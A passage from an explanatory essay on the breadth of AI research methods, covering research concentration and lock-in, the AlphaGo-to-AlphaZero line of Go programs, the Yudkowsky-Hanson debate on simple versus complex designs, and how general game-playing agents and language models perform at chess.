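Klinger and colleagues used the same data to compare papers that had at least one author from a company with all the others. They drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, using papers published after 2015. The samples had to be equal in size because a larger collection tends to cover more topics. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. They concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems, reinforcement learning and the graphics processors used for deep learning, whereas universities did relatively more work on medical imaging, health care, epidemics, law and ethics.

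A second comparison, of 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, gave less clear results. It adjusted for how much each organisation published. On the measures that take account of shares, all twelve estimates have companies as the narrower group, but only three are statistically significant by the usual standard. On Weitzman's measure, companies are narrower in some estimates and broader in others. The narrowest organisations included Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, though these individual estimates are very uncertain. Perhaps the main divide is between the largest, most prestigious institutions and the rest, rather than between companies and universities.

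Company papers may also influence what other researchers work on. They received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and were still cited about twice as often after adjusting for their age, topics and number of institutions involved. Around 60% of them had a co-author from a university. Klinger and colleagues suspect companies are pulling academic research towards their own interests, but say they haven't tested this. Researchers might cite company papers more because the papers are better, or because they come with code that others can use.

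### How a field can settle on a worse method

Researchers can converge on one method before they know how good the alternatives could become. Suppose method A correctly answers 60% of the questions on a test and method B answers 50%. A year's work by one team adds two percentage points to either, but A can never exceed 80% while B could reach 95%, and nobody knows these limits.

A team that has to publish within a year can get 62% with method A or 52% with method B. Ten such teams will all choose A, and together they reach its limit in a year, which leaves B 30 points behind. If all ten switched to B, they could close that gap in a year and a half. One team alone would need 15 years and would publish worse results than its rivals the whole time. The field therefore stays with A, the worse method, even though each team chose sensibly.

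Economists call this lock-in. Klinger and colleagues give the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor as examples. Early military demand made the light-water reactor standard, although it was less suitable for civilian power. They also cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from keeping an alternative going. Lock-in gets stronger as students learn to use the dominant technology and companies write software for it, because this makes it more attractive to newcomers.

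In AI, much of what people build around a method is hardware. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that whether a research idea succeeds depends partly on whether the computers of its time happen to suit it. She called this the "hardware lottery". Many of the key concepts behind deep learning date from the 1950s and the 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they had much more data and could run their networks on graphics processors developed for video games. According to Klinger and colleagues, deep learning then attracted investment that paid for more data and more computers, which improved it further.

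The lottery can't be the whole explanation, since deep learning still had to work well on the hardware it got. But comparing two methods may be unfair when one has had decades of suitable chips and the other hasn't. Lock-in can also end, as the history of neural networks shows. They were a minority interest for long periods, but a few people kept working on them, so they were available when conditions changed. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum took hope from this in a 2017 interview that Klinger and colleagues quote, though he thought his own approach might need "another couple decades".

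Since then a different kind of concentration has become common. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on very broad data that others then adapt to many tasks. They warned of homogenisation, in which every product built on such a model inherits its defects. A market of 100 equally popular products, from tax software to a program that summarises medical notes, has a diversity of 0.99 if we count products. If they all run on three models with equal shares, counting models instead gives 0.67. If the three models are transformers with similar training, at a distance of 0.2 from one another, diversity is 0.13. Repairing a shared model can improve many products at once. But if the models share a weakness that nobody can repair, users will find it hard to switch to anything without it.

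### What AI researchers think of the current approach

A 2025 survey suggests that many researchers think the field has settled too early. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked a panel of 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of the field. Their report, AAAI (2025), has a chapter on the diversity of research approaches and draws on a survey of the society's community with 475 respondents. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. The article's headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

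The 76% probably doesn't refer to all 475 respondents, although Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents it that way. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (systems with a physical body, such as robots). If the share who chose general AI was between these, the 76% would be about 110 to 200 people. People who choose a theme are also likely to have stronger views on it than people who skip it.

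Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students, so the survey mostly shows what academics think. Academics may be better at judging alternatives to deep learning, since they work on a wider range of subjects, but they have less experience of training the largest models. People at the companies have that experience, but also a financial interest in being optimistic about those models. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with statements by the heads of two AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that general AI might arrive as early as 2026. But Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told reporters that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

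Many respondents wanted a mixture of methods. Of those who answered the question, 62% said human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. That figure is hard to interpret because a system doesn't divide neatly into symbolic and non-symbolic percentages, but they clearly didn't expect neural networks to be enough. Gizmodo reports that 90% of respondents thought the gap between public perceptions of AI and the reality was hindering research, and that 74% of those said hype was driving the direction of research.

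Four months after the report, AI models wrote their gold-medal Olympiad proofs in ordinary language. This counts against the view that reasoning at that level must be half symbolic, at least in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence against the 76%. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the panel identified included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and understanding of the physical world. A model can write excellent proofs without overcoming any of these.

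It is also unclear whether the new models count as scaling up current approaches. Training by rewarding correct answers was already in use when the panel was writing, but it involves more than making a language model bigger. Respondents could therefore defend an answer of "unlikely" by calling it a new idea, or "likely" by calling it more of the same. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factuality, gave a reason to discount the scepticism somewhat. He told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

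### Alternatives in use and in development

Some alternatives to deep learning are more widely used than the attention they get would suggest. *Rebalancing Our AI Portfolio* (Forbus, 2024) lists deep learning, knowledge graphs and automated reasoning as three current revolutions in AI. Knowledge graphs are databases of explicitly stated facts, and the largest contain billions of facts. Companies including Google and Microsoft use them to improve web search and answer questions. Engineers use automated reasoning to plan deliveries and to look for faults in software, including Facebook's 100 million lines of code. Forbus was a member of the AAAI panel and wants more support for these methods, so his choice of examples is not neutral. But the examples are real, and a measure based only on research papers could easily miss them, because a method that works reliably may no longer produce many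 papers.

The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) recommends, on historical grounds, exploring "along a broad front". Symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each dominated AI for a time before being replaced, and the paper argues that we should expect the same of deep neural networks. The policy is reasonable, but we can't predict from three past cases whether the next change will come in five years or fifty, or which of today's minor methods will matter. The paper also grew out of discussions with AAAI fellows, so it doesn't independently confirm the AAAI survey.

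Some of this exploration now takes place in new companies. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start one that would develop world models. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings will change, so that a machine can simulate the results of its actions before taking them. Whether this makes the field much more diverse depends on the distance we assign between world models and language models. They are close in method, since world models are usually also neural networks and learn by similar adjustments to their connections, but they are further apart if we compare what they learn to predict, which is physical events for world models and the next piece of text for language models.

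A small company also barely improves the balance between methods. If a field that used only one method moved 1% of its work to a completely different one, the Rao-Stirling index would rise from 0 to 0.02, while Weitzman's measure would rise from 0 to 1, the same as if half the field had moved. Weitzman's measure seems better for judging what such a company adds, because if the main approach stalls, researchers will need a developed alternative to move to, even if few people have been working on it.

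## Go, and the dispute over one simple method replacing many

Between 2015 and 2018 Google DeepMind built a series of Go programs, each of which was simpler than its predecessor and beat it. In October 2017 Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence about how general AI would arrive. Robin Hanson, an economist who expects general AI to need a very large number of tools, thought it was hardly evidence.

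### Why chess methods failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give Go about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 turns per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Nobody can search either game to the end, but Go's larger number of moves means that even a shallow search takes far more computation. With the best possible ordering of moves, an alpha-beta search six turns deep evaluates about 86,000 positions in chess and 31 million in Go.

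Faster hardware might have made up that difference, but evaluation was a worse problem. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and whether a group is safe or already lost may depend on a fight that ends 50 moves later. According to *Learning to Play*, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked.

The first big improvement came from avoiding the evaluation function. A program can judge a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves. If White wins 60 of 100 such playouts, the position is worth about 60% to White. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, runs more playouts through the moves that have done well, so the program searches deepest where good play is most likely. The method brought Go programs to strong amateur level. As Silver and colleagues point out, it also led to advances in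 planning, scheduling and other fields, which is what McCarthy had hoped chess research would do.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. DeepMind trained the first, a policy network, on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other research groups. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. After a day, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

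DeepMind then had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself and used one position from each to train a value network, which estimates who will win. Training it on whole games had worked badly because successive positions differ by only one stone, so the network memorised the results.

To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each turn, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, and the other is a bonus:

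*bonus ∝ P / (1 + N)*

*P* is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. When the simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout, and uses this score to update its estimate of each move that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

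Suppose the bonus is exactly *P*/(1 + *N*) and there are three possible moves.

| Move | Average result | P | N | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 (untried) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The next simulation tries B, which has done worse than A so far but has had only one trial. If this simulation scores 0.35, B's average falls to 0.40 and its bonus to 0.10, and the search goes back to A. The search passes over C for now but will eventually choose it, because in the full formula the bonus also grows with the total number of simulations. This is close to the forward pruning that McCarthy wanted chess programs to use, except that the search can return to a move it has neglected.

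In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, although it lost two of five faster, informal games. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts removed or replaced, a check that Clune found lacking in other combined systems. They rated each version on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The complete program, running on one machine, scored 2,890. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the playouts, and 2,077 with a much cruder policy in place of the policy network. Each part improved the program's play in this test, so AlphaGo looked like a success for combining methods.

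### What DeepMind took out

DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* a year and a half after the match with Lee. In it, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which did without several of those parts. It used no human games, no playouts and no handcrafted descriptions of the position. Its single network took only the stones on the board and the recent moves as input, and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.

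In AlphaGo Zero the search provides the examples that human games used to provide. Suppose the network gives a move 10%, but after 1,600 simulations the search has spent 60% of its tries on it. The search has looked ahead, so its figure is usually the better one, and training shifts the network's 10% towards 60%. Training also shifts the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result. In symbols, it reduces

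*(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²*

Here *z* is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's prediction of it, *π* is the share of the search given to each move and *p* is the probability the network assigns to that move. The last term keeps the network's weights, *θ*, small. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better examples for the next round.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version by 100 games to none. During training it discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later it played new variations more often. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that human players learn early.

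DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and the playouts. The version that beat Lee had a rating of 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Improving the design while keeping the human knowledge therefore gained 1,119 points, and dropping the human knowledge gained another 327. The comparison is rough, since the programs may also have differed in how long they trained, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the better design.

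*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that removed some of what was still specific to Go in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position, because a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry, allowed for draws, and used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), though with a separate network for each game.

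Its chess opponent, Stockfish, was built with the older approach. People had written features for king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, and a long list of rules about which moves to skip.

| Game | Training time to overtake an earlier program | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
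| Go | 8 hours (the version that beat Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years on one. The Chessprogramming wiki also records criticism of the match conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero. DeepMind answered much of this criticism in 2018 with 1,000 new games. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (*Chess.com*, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, and that it also won matches in which Stockfish had ten times as much time. According to The Next Web (2018), the final versions had trained for nine hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go.

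### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to be spread across many companies that supplied one another with knowledge and specialised components. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against this, for roughly these reasons:

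1. If strong AI depended on accumulated knowledge and on components from many suppliers, we would expect to see this in Go.
2. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and much of AlphaGo's machinery, and became stronger.
3. One laboratory took Go from programs that could not challenge a professional to programs far beyond any human in about two years.
4. So the design of a system, which he called its architecture, matters more than accumulated knowledge, and other abilities could arrive just as abruptly.

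He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. But he replied that people also have all the information they need to work out Go, and it took them centuries. He said that anyone who thinks the rest of the world is different should write that down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

That is a fair request, but the first premise remains the weakest. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program that knows them can play millions of games without new data from the world, but no program can learn by self-play how a drug affects the liver. The third premise also needs qualifying, because DeepMind published its method and volunteers soon rebuilt AlphaGo Zero with donated computer time.

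Hanson's reply had a different starting point:

1. The question is whether one system could outgrow the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy.
2. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or making predictions by linear regression.
3. These tools have never been enough. People solve most problems with complex combinations of them, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity.
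4. AlphaGo Zero is one more tool of this kind, so it says little about whether simple tools will ever be enough.

The comparison with sorting is a little unfair, because earlier Go programs had relied on complex machinery built from centuries of human expertise, and AlphaGo Zero played better without it. Nothing similar had happened with sorting. One reader of the exchange also pointed out that removing complex details had improved performance in this case. Still, Hanson's view had always allowed for fast progress in narrow tools, and a Go program is a narrow tool.

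Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. His argument can still hold, because an event that is improbable on both views can be evidence for one of them. Hanson's position amounts to saying that AlphaGo was about equally likely on both views. He also pointed out that anyone who counts the arrival of a powerful new tool as evidence must count every day without one as evidence the other way.

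The two mainly disagree about whether good enough simple tools would eventually make the complex combinations unnecessary. Hanson thought they wouldn't, but he granted that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

### A test that both sides could use

A reader who leaned towards Hanson named two things that would change their mind: a scientific consensus that the human brain has a simple, uniform design, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this kind of evidence would be the most relevant.

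Another reader thought such a record had already begun, because similar neural networks had recently transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari video games. The first reader suggested instead that the technology might only just have become practical, and that people might be trying it on the simplest problems first. If so, complexity would return as they moved on to harder problems and had to add subsystems and special cases. If Yudkowsky was right, each new idea would instead let the system learn something people had been designing by hand, and this would keep happening.

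The test depends on how we measure complexity. One suggestion was to use the size of the finished program, but its proposer saw that the training data must count for something too. Otherwise one could call a short interpreter the program and treat the complicated code it runs as data. By this standard, a library of human writing adds a great deal of complexity, while games of self-play add very little because they come from the rules.

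### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded more broadly from AI's history, including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers treat the computing power they have as fixed, so building in human knowledge is among the few ways to improve results within one project. But much more computing power becomes available slightly later, and methods that can use it overtake those that relied on human knowledge.

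Sutton agrees in part with each side of the earlier debate. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks we can do without handcrafted knowledge, but he attributes progress to cheaper computation, which Hanson emphasised and Yudkowsky played down. He also considers the contents of minds endlessly complex, much as Hanson does, but thinks that instead of writing those contents down, people should build only the methods by which a machine can find them.

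David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, seemed to draw the opposite lesson. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, he says AlphaGo Zero showed that algorithms matter much more than data or computing power. The article contrasts its four processors with the 48 of the version that beat Lee, but those figures cover only match play, not training. In training, each move took about 0.4 seconds of search. At 150 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games come to more than nine years of searching, so to finish in three days DeepMind must have run about a thousand searches at once. Better algorithms made the computation much more effective, but AlphaGo Zero still needed a lot of it.

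The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that human ingenuity was still involved, because people design the networks. Convolutional networks for images, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears. AlphaGo Zero partly supports him, because it still used some knowledge supplied by its developers, though much less than Stockfish's developers had to supply. Silver and colleagues list this knowledge, which includes the complete rules and a network shaped to fit the grid of the board.

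DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson keeps proving right and asks which problems it applies to. This seems the better objection. All of Sutton's cases had either an easy way to check an answer or a large supply of examples, and extra computation is less useful where neither exists. The studies that support Sutton mostly cover problems that have one or the other. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, cites one study that found strong adherence to his principles in 20 years of computer vision papers, and another in which general techniques for stabilising training beat improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The first is weaker support than it sounds, because researchers can adhere to a wrong principle.

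### Applying the test to language models

Language processing used to require separate systems for translation, summarising, answering questions and judging the tone of a review. A large language model does all of these with one trained network. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores the two men's predictions, describes GPT-3 as mostly one giant transformer, probably with a simpler architecture than AlphaGo, which combined two networks with a tree search. Later models became much more capable while keeping the same basic kind of network. Judged by the number of parts in the design, the evidence supports Yudkowsky.

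The evidence favours Hanson if we count the training data. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, but developers train language models on a significant fraction of everything people have written, and they carefully choose the mixture, such as how much computer code to include. According to the essay, the paper on Google's model PaLM 2 credits 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture. Even among game-playing programs, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, in which players can't see everything their opponents do, started by learning from human play. Yudkowsky had summed up AlphaGo Zero's lesson as "our accumulated skills are crap", but the most general systems so far have learned mainly from those skills.

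The software around the network is mixed evidence on whether one simple method replaces many. Products built on language models now search the web, run code, store notes and pass work between several copies of a model. Training has made some earlier additions unnecessary. People used to get better answers by writing prompts that led a model through a problem in stages, until companies trained models to do this unprompted. Yudkowsky's view predicts this continuing simplification. Other additions will probably last, because training can't cover events that happen after it ends, and a calculator does long division more reliably and with less computation than a network.

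Capable products are combinations of tools, as Hanson expected, but in many of them the language model itself determines when to search and when to run code. In Minsky's design, critics did this job, but nobody knew how to build them. Hanson had called managing complexity the main difficulty, and one fairly simple tool now does part of it, though engineers still write a good deal of software to control what the model may do and to catch its mistakes.

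In chess, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 to evaluate positions. They later deleted the handcrafted evaluation but kept alpha-beta search and many of its special rules. Learned evaluation replaced human judgement about positions, as Sutton would predict, but AlphaZero's complete method did not replace the rest of the engine.

### How the two men's predictions did

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* covers what both men wrote and said between 2008 and 2013. For each disagreement, it compares how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by later events, which is essentially a comparison of likelihoods.

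Yudkowsky clearly did better on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, while Yudkowsky had thought it close to worthless. Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, but progress in the following years depended on enormous increases in computation. Hanson was also right that designs would converge and that improvements in one project would help others, since a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text.

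Other items are harder to score. Hanson expected AI systems to share what they had learned quite easily, and the essay credits him because developers often reuse parts of trained networks. Some commenters would give the point to Yudkowsky, because two language models can't readily share knowledge except by training on each other's output, and developers mostly train new models from scratch. Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate for simple designs that generalise widely. The essay reports no clear statement of this in the 700-page record, only related claims, such as that AI is a handful of insights away from human level. If that means progress comes through a few big discoveries, the essay favours Hanson's picture of many small improvements.

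Overall, the essay puts Hanson slightly ahead, based on a small number of predictions. One commenter divides the credit differently and, I think, more usefully for the question of methods. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky was right about very general architectures and about general AI coming sooner, and Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. The commenter would wait to judge most of the rest, because Yudkowsky's central prediction is about what happens once AI can improve itself, and he always expected things to change a great deal at that point.

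## General method, general system, general learner

AlphaZero learned three board games by almost the same procedure but needed a separate network for each, so it is general in one sense and narrow in another. The word "general" covers at least three different claims:

- A general method is one training procedure that works on many tasks, with a separate trained system for each.
- A general system is one trained system that performs many tasks.
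- A general learner is a system that picks up unfamiliar tasks after its developers have built and trained it.

A teaching method may work for every school subject even if each pupil studies only one, and a pupil who has passed exams in ten subjects may still be slow to learn an eleventh. The same distinctions apply to agents, AI systems that act in an environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, can serve many tasks if it receives the goal as an input. The paper treats coping with tasks and environments new to the agent as a further difficulty.

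### One procedure for many Atari games

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play 49 Atari 2600 video games. Researchers liked these games as a test of generality because they are varied and because, as *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) notes, independent developers made them. AI researchers therefore couldn't have shaped the games to suit their own programs.

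DQN's network took the last few screens as input and estimated, for every possible action, how many points it would eventually lead to. Training moved each estimate towards a target:

*target = points just scored + γ × best estimate for the next screen*

The discount factor, *γ*, is slightly below 1 and makes later points count for less. Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 10 points. The program moves left and scores 1 point, and the network's highest estimate for any move on the next screen is 12. With *γ* at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so training raises the estimate of 10 a little. Training uses the score, so nobody has to label moves as good or bad.

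DQN was a general method: DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games, and reported a level of play comparable to a professional games tester's. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* claims that DQN worked "out of the box" across the games, which is mostly fair, although DeepMind had picked the settings by trying them on five of the games. DQN was not a general system, because DeepMind trained a new network for every game, and none of the networks learned anything from the other 48 games. Each network had the equivalent of 38 days of play, while the human tester had about two hours of practice.

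Later programs scored far higher on average, but an average can hide complete failures. Researchers express Atari results as a percentage, with random play at 0% and the human benchmark at 100%. A program that scored 1,000% on 51 games and 0% on six others would average 895%. Actual results were similar. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, DeepMind's MuZero beat the benchmark on 51 of the 57 games that had become the standard set, and another program, R2D2, beat it on 52. Such programs often scored ten times the benchmark, but where they fell short of it, they often failed to learn the game at all.

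These failures had two main causes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of actions before scoring anything, so a program that tries actions at random has almost nothing to learn from. In *Skiing*, a player gets a five-second penalty for each missed gate, but the game applies the penalties only at the end of the run. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its full weight and has almost no effect on what the program learns, whereas with a *γ* of 0.9999 it keeps 90%.

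Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, was the first program to beat the benchmark on all 57 games. It gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it learns 32 policies at once, each with a different combination of bonus and discount factor. A separate controller tracks which policies score best in the current game and uses those more often. The method is more general than DQN because the program makes adjustments that researchers would otherwise have to make for each game, but it still learned every game separately.

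Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the benchmark understates what people can achieve. Agent57 also needed a huge amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after one billion frames and after 90 billion, which is more than 47 years of continuous play. Its score in the game *Alien* rose from about 3,000 to 253,000 between those points. A newer program, MEME, scored about 41,000 at *Alien* after only 200 million frames, so much of that practice was avoidable.

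### With and without the rules

AlphaZero used the rules of a game to work out which position each move would lead to. Its successor, MuZero, did this without the rules. It trained a network to predict the information needed for a search (the reward, the promising moves and the likely winner), then searched using those predictions. The same method could therefore handle both board games and Atari games, where nobody supplies the rules in a form that a search can use. In board games, MuZero was still given a list of the legal moves in the current position. Like AlphaZero, it had a separate network for each game.

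General game playing, a research area with its own competition since 2005, gives programs the rules of a game but no chance to train on it in advance. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong et al., 2026) traces the area to dissatisfaction with systems built for a single game. The organisers send each program the rules in a logical language, including the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as winning. The program has a short time to prepare and then plays without human help. Its developers don't know which games will come up, so they can't write an opening book or an evaluation function for any of them. Deep Blue couldn't have entered because it was built only for chess. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007 and 2008, used Monte Carlo tree search, which suits the competition because it can simulate a game to the end using only the rules.

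These programs take on unfamiliar tasks after their developers have finished work on them, so they are general learners, but only in a severely limited sense. They are given a formal statement of the rules, which lets them simulate any sequence of moves perfectly, so they don't have to do most of what a person does when learning a game by watching others play. Nobody can write such a statement for tasks such as cooking or negotiating, so this approach doesn't work for them.

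### One network for many tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind system that learned 604 tasks with one network and one set of weights. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted the data from every task, including text, images, button presses and the forces applied at a robot's joints, into sequences of tokens, the units that language models read and write. A transformer then learned to predict the parts of each sequence that Gato would have to produce. When Gato runs, the context determines whether it outputs words or movements.

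Gato, which DeepMind called a "generalist agent", was plainly a general system, but the number of tasks it performed is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose we put Agent57's 57 networks into one program that recognises which game is on the screen and switches to the right network. That program would perform 57 tasks, but it would be no better than Agent57 at learning the next one. Gato uses a single set of weights, so it isn't such a crude arrangement, but the number of tasks doesn't show whether learning some of them helped with the others.

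A system can do well on every task it has practised and still fail on a similar one. In a small experiment, *Programmable Agents* (2017) tested a standard kind of network on reaching for blocks. In one version of the test, the network managed all four tasks when it was trained on all of them. When the researchers left one target out of the training, it did well on the others but failed completely on the missing one. The network had enough capacity for the fourth task, but learning the others hadn't taught it to reach for a block in general.

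*RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot-control system that followed Gato's training procedure. The system learned 240 tasks, and its developers then trained it on 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of each real-robot task. It did learn new tasks after its original training, but people had to collect the demonstrations and run the extra training. A person who can stack blocks doesn't usually need a hundred demonstrations of a similar task. Still, training it this way is much less work than building a new robot controller, so whether a system counts as a general learner depends partly on how much help we allow.

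### How well language models play chess

Large language models are general systems on a much larger scale than Gato. They also do something that looks like general learning. A user can describe a new task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model will often do it without any change to its weights. But a model is trained on so much text that we rarely know whether a task is new to it. Chess isn't, since the internet is full of chess books and recorded games. That makes chess a poor test of whether these models can learn, though it is still a good test of how skilled a very broad system is at one old, well-measured task.

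In 2025, general language models were not very skilled at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on its low setting, a rating of about 758, which is only slightly better than an average player and far below a master. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, at about 1,750. The two studies used different opponents and methods, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse. A more useful comparison is within the second study, where a network of the same general type as a language model, but trained only on chess, reached an estimated 2,630. The same method can produce either a specialist or a generalist, depending on the training data.

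*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) compares newer general models with a specialist called Queen. Queen joins a small general-purpose language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela, so the language model can read Leela's internal representation of a position. The researchers first trained the connection on questions about the board. They then had Queen explain its choice of move and the positions after its best candidate moves, combined these into a better explanation, and trained Queen to produce the combined version directly. Seven rounds of this raised Queen's rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

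Each model played 32 games against engines of various strengths. The ratings are on the scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2,730. The puzzle column gives the percentage of 1,000 tactical puzzles in which the model's first move was not a mistake. The last column gives a score for how well its explanations used chess concepts.

| Model | Rating | First move in puzzles | Use of concepts (out of 5) |
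|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2,697 | 91.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 82.5% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 81.9% | 3.61 |

A lead of 496 points over Gemini means that Queen should score about 95% against it. Queen has about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), roughly a thousandth as many as Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the general models. The general models explained the ideas behind the moves better than Queen did, though GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading and may have favoured its own style. Queen's explanations sometimes mentioned patterns that weren't on the board.

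Specialisation doesn't guarantee skill, since C1-4B, another small language model adapted to chess, lost all 32 of its games. Queen's strength depends heavily on Leela, and an early version fell from 1,782 to 514 without it. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that their recipe could also work for robotics and operating computers, which would make it a general method, but so far they have tried it only on chess.

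A system that plays chess at a rating of 2,000 and also translates, programs and answers legal questions is much better evidence of progress towards general AI than Deep Blue was, even though general models are far behind Deep Blue in peak skill. Beating a champion is therefore the wrong milestone for detecting this kind of progress. A language model that can run software may also reach that milestone easily, by starting Stockfish and copying its moves. That would satisfy someone who only wants the game won, but anyone measuring what the model has learned would have to decide whether the skill counts as the model's own.

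### Uneven skill across games

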